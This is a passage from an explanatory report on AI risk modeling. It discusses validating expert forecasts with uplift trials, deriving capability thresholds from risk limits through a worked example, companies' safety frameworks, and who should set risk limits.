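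LEAP is more useful for its shorter-term questions. As these resolve, the institute can publish each expert's score next to that expert's catastrophe estimates, as it did for groups in the tournament.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson et al., September 2026) describes validating AI risk models as a circular problem. Nobody can show that a risk model is valid until it has been tested against real outcomes, but its purpose is to help prevent those outcomes. Flood insurers avoid this problem because they have flood records. The closest equivalent for AI would be records of near misses and smaller incidents, but few people document these well.

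Participants in their workshop saw several problems with incident data. Developers tend to highlight successes, and sources differ widely on how much damage an attack caused. Databases often record that an incident happened without describing the tools involved. Lists of software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's contribution even when other sources confirm it. If an expert correctly predicts 40 AI-assisted attacks but the database lists only 15, her forecast will score badly. An organiser can avoid this by asking how many attacks the database will list, but then the question partly tests how well she knows the database.

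Better reporting would help. The workshop's participants cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a neutral body that collects reports from people who might hesitate to tell a regulator. They also suggested legally protecting companies that disclose risks in good faith.

Attackers' behaviour is even harder to measure. Trial volunteers follow rules and are paid by the hour, so a trial can't show how many people want to build a weapon, how long they would persist, or whether they would trust a chatbot with their plans. An AI company's logs contain some evidence, but only about people who used that company's model, and people who run a downloadable model on their own computers leave no such logs.

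As criminals adopt AI, investigators will also find it difficult to observe attacks made without it, which are the baseline for estimating uplift. Jackson and colleagues conclude that analysts may be able to estimate uplift only through studies with recruited participants. Those studies are also getting harder to run, as METR found with its developers. Active Site blocked AI tools on its equipment, but four of the 76 people in the comparison group still reported using them occasionally.

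OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. No trial can fully recreate such a baseline, because people recruited today have spent years learning from AI. The alternative is to compare each model with whatever is currently available, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that uplift could then seem small for every new model even as the absolute danger grew.

Finally, trial results go out of date quickly. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. METR's returning developers went from 19 percent slower with AI to 18 percent faster in less than a year. An expert who predicted the first result correctly may have understood how developers work or may just have been skeptical of AI in general, and only a second trial with newer models could show which. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, which would give a panel new questions each time.

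### What a partial check can show

Jackson and colleagues suggest validating a risk model one part at a time. Analysts would compare a trial's result with the model's estimate for the same step before adding the result to the model, because a result the model already includes can't test it. If a risk model had used the forecasters' 27 percent for novices with AI, the Active Site trial would have shown that this factor was about five times too high. The model's total would also have been about five times too high, unless other errors offset this one.

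One check of this kind settles only one factor. In the earlier example with four independent factors, the total was uncertain by 4× in either direction. If a trial determined one factor exactly, the total would still be uncertain by 3.3×.

Experts also have to judge how much the checked step affects the overall risk. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a new trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. The median estimate of the yearly outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. No trial has tested this judgement that a fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double the risk.

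Respondents' estimates of the outbreak risk barely depended on how well they had predicted the trial. The 15 most accurate respondents had a median of 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for everyone, a small difference given that the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent. The range of answers narrowed considerably in a follow-up survey of 65 respondents, taken after they learned the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Respondents had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so some may have moved towards the group rather than responded to the result.

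Without outcomes to check a risk model against, analysts can still test whether it is internally consistent. Jackson and colleagues recommend varying each input to see how much the final risk changes. An error in one input matters less if varying it widely hardly changes the result. Analysts can also check whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the estimates. A model can pass both tests and still be wrong, but the tests show which input to study in the next trial.

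For now, an organiser could use performance weights for factors similar to those measured in trials, such as how many novices complete a laboratory procedure, and equal weights for the rest, such as how many people would try. However, SaferAI keeps each expert's estimates together in its simulation, and separate weights for each factor would break that link. The organiser would have to run the model with and without separate weights to see whether the total changes.

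## Setting the threshold from the pooled estimate

Whichever weights the organiser uses, the risk model gives a distribution of risk for each capability level the experts judged. To set a capability threshold, somebody has to choose a limit on risk, and the analysts then find the capability level at which the estimate reaches it. The calculation is quick, but its result depends on choices that people should make before they see the estimates.

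### From a limit to a test score

Suppose a regulator decides that a model may not raise the yearly chance of a certain kind of successful attack above 1 in 1,000, and analysts expect ten attempts a year. If every attempt has the same small chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about ten times as large. The limit for a single attempt is therefore about 1 in 10,000.

Suppose a panel has estimated how often attempts would succeed if attackers had a model that scored 20, 40 or 60 on a test. The table gives invented pooled estimates, in successes per 100,000 attempts.

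| Model's test score | Median, performance weights | Median, equal weights | Mean, performance weights | 95% quantile, performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 5 | 5.8 | 20 |
| 40 | 6 | 12 | 13.8 | 50 |
| 60 | 15 | 30 | 33 | 120 |
| **Score at which the estimate reaches 10** | 51 | 36 | 33 | below 20 |

With performance weights, the median crosses the limit between scores of 40 and 60. The estimates grow by multiples, so the analysts interpolate between the two points on a logarithmic scale. The limit lies ln(10/6) / ln(15/6) = 0.56 of the way between them, which gives a threshold of 40 + 0.56 × 20 = 51. With equal weights, the median crosses between 20 and 40, and the same calculation gives 36. Interpolating on an ordinary scale would give 49 and 34, so the choice of scale matters little here.

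The number of attempts matters much more. With 30 attempts a year instead of 10, the limit for each attempt falls to 3.3 in 100,000, and the performance-weighted median reaches it at a score of 23 instead of 51. A better model may also attract more attackers, so analysts should compare the yearly limit with the yearly risk at each score rather than divide that limit by a fixed number of attempts.

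The same table shows how effective a company's safeguards would have to be. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) points out that a risk limit and a capability level together determine the minimum safeguards. At a score of 60, the mean is 33 successes per 100,000 attempts, so safeguards would have to stop about 70 percent of attempts to meet the limit.

### Median, mean or 95 percent quantile

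In this example, the choice of quantile affects the threshold more than the choice of weights. Switching from performance weights to equal weights lowers the threshold by 15 points. Switching from the median to the 95 percent quantile lowers it by more than 30, because that quantile is already twice the limit at a score of 20. A regulator who wanted to be 95 percent sure that the true rate was below the limit would have to set the threshold below 20, and the panel would have to judge weaker models to establish how far below.

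The median is a poor guide to rare events. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that a kind of attack cannot work, but sees a 10 percent chance that it works once in 1,000 attempts. Her median success rate is zero, but her mean, which is the chance that the next attempt succeeds, is a tenth of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. A limit on the probability of an event should therefore be compared with the mean. The means in the table assume bell curves on a logarithmic scale. They are about twice the medians and give a threshold of 33.

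The mean depends heavily on the upper tail, so one expert's extreme estimate can dominate it. A high quantile provides a margin of safety, as when GNS Science used the 84th percentile to protect its volcanologists, but it can also stop a company from releasing a harmless model because the experts know little about it.

A regulator can use both figures. Koessler and colleagues describe industries with two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and between the two the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. In the invented example, the company could start extra tests and cheap safeguards at the score where the 95 percent quantile reaches the limit, and apply its full safeguards from a score of 33, where the mean reaches it. The regulator should fix this rule before the panel meets, as with the weights, so that a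 company can't choose 51 as the threshold after seeing the table.

### Defining the limit

A limit is incomplete until the events it covers are defined. If the annual limit of 1 in 1,000 has to cover ten equally likely kinds of attack, the limit for each kind is 1 in 10,000 a year. The limit for each attempt then falls to 1 in 100,000, below every estimate in the table. American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016, they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same.

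The number of companies the limit applies to also matters. If five companies are each allowed to add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster, together they could add about 5 in 1,000. A regulator can cap the total and divide it among developers, which a company can't do alone.

For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk that a model causes. They would measure it in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Analysts have to estimate the risk without the model before anyone can choose a sensible limit.

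If that baseline includes competitors' current models, a company can excuse a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's model. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company might then behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to. A baseline fixed at one point in time, such as OpenAI's, avoids this problem.

### Advice and practice since 2024

Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies derive their capability thresholds from risk limits in roughly this way. They noticed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe, not how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or defenders may improve.

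The calculation was not meant to bind anyone. A company might keep a threshold that the estimates suggest is too high if it had good reasons to distrust them, or if the capability had large benefits. Exceeding a risk limit might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, instead of automatically stopping a release. This is sensible while the estimates are so uncertain, but a company that can set aside an inconvenient estimate will be tempted to do so, so it should at least have to publish its reasons.

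Companies had mostly not followed the advice by the end of 2025. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reviewed twelve companies' policies and found none that stated a tolerable risk as a combination of probability and severity. None described a process for choosing one or tried to show in advance that its thresholds and safeguards would keep the risk below it. OpenAI quantified severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses) but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. SaferAI assessed only published policies, so a company may have an unpublished limit.

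The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of a safety scorecard for AI companies, quotes Anthropic as saying it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons capabilities. Anthropic kept a list of specific capabilities of concern and shared it only with selected organisations.

Policies published in 2026 have not closed the gap. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy tied each capability level to the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not provide them. In the current version, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail, ahead of time, which tests will show that a threshold has been passed. It asks developers for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. Google's April update still defines its thresholds as levels of capability. METR found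 that xAI and Magic, unlike most companies, rely heavily on benchmark scores. A score is a sound threshold only if somebody has linked it to a level of risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 bars the company from releasing a model with High capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A company may have good reason to revise its policy at such a moment, because it has just learned something about the danger. But without a published risk limit, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision corrects a badly placed threshold or accepts more risk.

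### Who should choose the limit

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey on who should set thresholds, run by researchers from Oxford, GovAI and the OECD. They invited 379 experts in late 2024, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
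|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The participants agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay below a limit (1.44). They supported using risk thresholds to inform decisions about releasing a model (1.22), but were evenly balanced on a strict rule against releasing a model above the limit (0.00).

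Respondents gave only mild support to basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (0.54), the approach Schuett had proposed with Koessler. On average, private-sector respondents were slightly against it (−0.08), while the others were in favour (0.70). Only about a fifth of those who reported their sector worked in the private sector, so this difference depends on about 25 people at most, some of whom may not have worked for AI developers.

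The survey is limited evidence of what society wants. Most of the invitations went to members of the OECD's network of AI experts, and the researchers acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. They also held a public consultation, but only 45 people took part. Eight stressed that the public should be consulted, and twelve stressed expert assessment. One objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

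The participants were no more certain about how to choose the number. They gave similar, moderate support to expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and weighing costs against benefits (0.59). They were neutral about inferring acceptable risk from the dangers people accept in daily life, such as driving. International maritime regulators have tried a more systematic method. They estimated aviation's benefit per death, measured by airline revenue, and applied that ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may not reflect benefits such as basic scientific advances.

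Someone must be accountable for the limit, so a regulator could consult a panel of stakeholders and then publish the limit under its own name. This would also provide the broad input that the survey's participants wanted. The panel should see estimates of the risk without the model, which it needs to judge what is tolerable. It should not yet see the curve for the new model, because it could then choose a limit to get the threshold it preferred. Until a regulator does this, a company can publish its own limit and explain how it chose it.

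### Safety margins and expiry dates

Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. The Dutch nuclear rules include such a margin. They limit the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 people to 1 in 100,000. For an accident that kills 100, the limit is 1 in 10 million, which is ten times lower than the 1 in a million that would keep the expected number of deaths the same.

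Capability thresholds need a second margin because models improve between tests. If a company tests every three months, its models gain about 8 points in that time, and the threshold is 33, it should start preparing safeguards when a model scores 25. The margin should be somewhat wider still because testers may fail to bring out a model's full ability.

These margins can compound unnoticed. An analyst might use the 95 percent quantile, a regulator might have made the limit ten times stricter to allow for uncertainty, and the company might subtract 8 points from the resulting score. Each step is reasonable, but together they could restrict models that pose almost no risk. It is better to state the uncorrected estimate first, then show how each margin changes the threshold.

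The estimate also goes out of date. Participants in Schuett and colleagues' survey wanted companies to check models against thresholds at regular intervals (1.41) and whenever a new version comes out (1.30). Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly higher risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has publicly analysed.

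Repeating the elicitation often would be hard, because a full study takes one to three months of work. An organiser could instead give each threshold an expiry date, perhaps a year away, and reconvene the panel earlier if something important changes, for example if a model reaches the highest score the experts judged, a new trial contradicts one of their estimates, or the number of attacks rises sharply. The new panel needs new seed questions, since the old answers are now public. If nobody renews the estimate by the expiry date, the company should treat the threshold as lower, so that it doesn't benefit from the delay.

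### What to publish

"Verifiable by external actors" received the highest average rating of all 98 statements in the survey (1.56). To verify a threshold, outsiders need to know the limit, who chose it and when, and the rule for weights and quantiles that the organiser fixed beforehand. They also need the pooled estimates at every capability level and the threshold each combination of weights and quantile would have given. In the invented example, these figures fit in one small table, which would show readers that the company's choices could have moved the threshold anywhere from below 20 to 51.

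Some details could help attackers, especially the list of steps in an attack and the help a model gives with each. An organiser can keep those private and still publish the curve relating test scores to overall risk, because nobody can learn how to build a weapon from a test score. Anthropic's policy usefully requires the company to disclose that each redaction exists and to aim to give a brief reason. Outside reviewers who have seen the private version can say whether the missing parts would change the conclusion.

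Companies should also say publicly when a model crosses a threshold. The survey's participants agreed with this (0.81), and agreed more strongly that a company should notify an independent public body (1.16). Private-sector participants supported notifying such a body less (0.50) than the others did (1.33).

### Uncertainty without probabilities

So far, the limit and the estimate have both been probabilities. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that probabilities are a poor fit for AI risk because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. In his example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. They might reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the degree of support for a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. Up to four sides could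 have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, and it would close if someone looked at the other three sides.

Lohn would have experts divide 100 percent among evidence that a catastrophe will happen (their "Belief" in it), evidence that it won't, and ignorance. This can show what a disagreement is about. In one study, a sceptical group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a concerned group put it at 25 percent. Lohn shows that both could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05 percent, if the sceptics saw strong evidence against it and the concerned group saw hardly any evidence either way. Researchers would then know to examine the evidence against catastrophe, because that is where the two groups disagree.

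A drawback of combining experts' estimates with belief functions is that the result depends on how analysts treat the weight each expert does not assign to catastrophe, and on which combination rule they use. Suppose one expert is 15 percent sure of a catastrophe and another is 20 percent sure. If the remaining weight in each answer represents ignorance, the combined Belief is 32 percent and the Plausibility is 100 percent. If it represents certainty that nothing will happen, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 3 percent and on safety with 0.85 × 0.80 = 68 percent, and they conflict on the other 29 percent. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3 percent and Plausibility is 32 percent. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2 percent.

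The same two answers can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3 to 32 percent, depending on how the analyst reads and combines them. Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent, which is rarely true of people who have read the same papers. Lohn describes another method for dependent evidence and concedes that having several rules with strange and varied results is an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts have had less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probabilities, and may be less accurate as a result.

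A risk limit often falls between the Belief and the Plausibility. If the Belief that a disaster will happen within a year is 0.01 percent, the Plausibility is 40 percent and the limit is 0.1 percent, the regulator still has to decide which number to compare with the limit, and that choice can matter even more than the choice of quantile. Seed questions also work less well. Analysts can check whether 90 percent ranges contain the true answer about 90 percent of the time, but a Belief of 20 percent with a Plausibility of 70 percent doesn't imply a simple hit rate they could check.

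Lohn's criticism applies most strongly to single numbers such as "a 10 percent chance of catastrophe". Experts who give quantiles for a success rate already show some of their ignorance by how wide they make their ranges, although Lohn objects that such distributions impose a structure that the evidence rarely justifies. He recommends still asking for the probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. An organiser could add both questions for the one or two factors that move the threshold most, and publish the answers alongside the pooled estimate without using them in the calculation.
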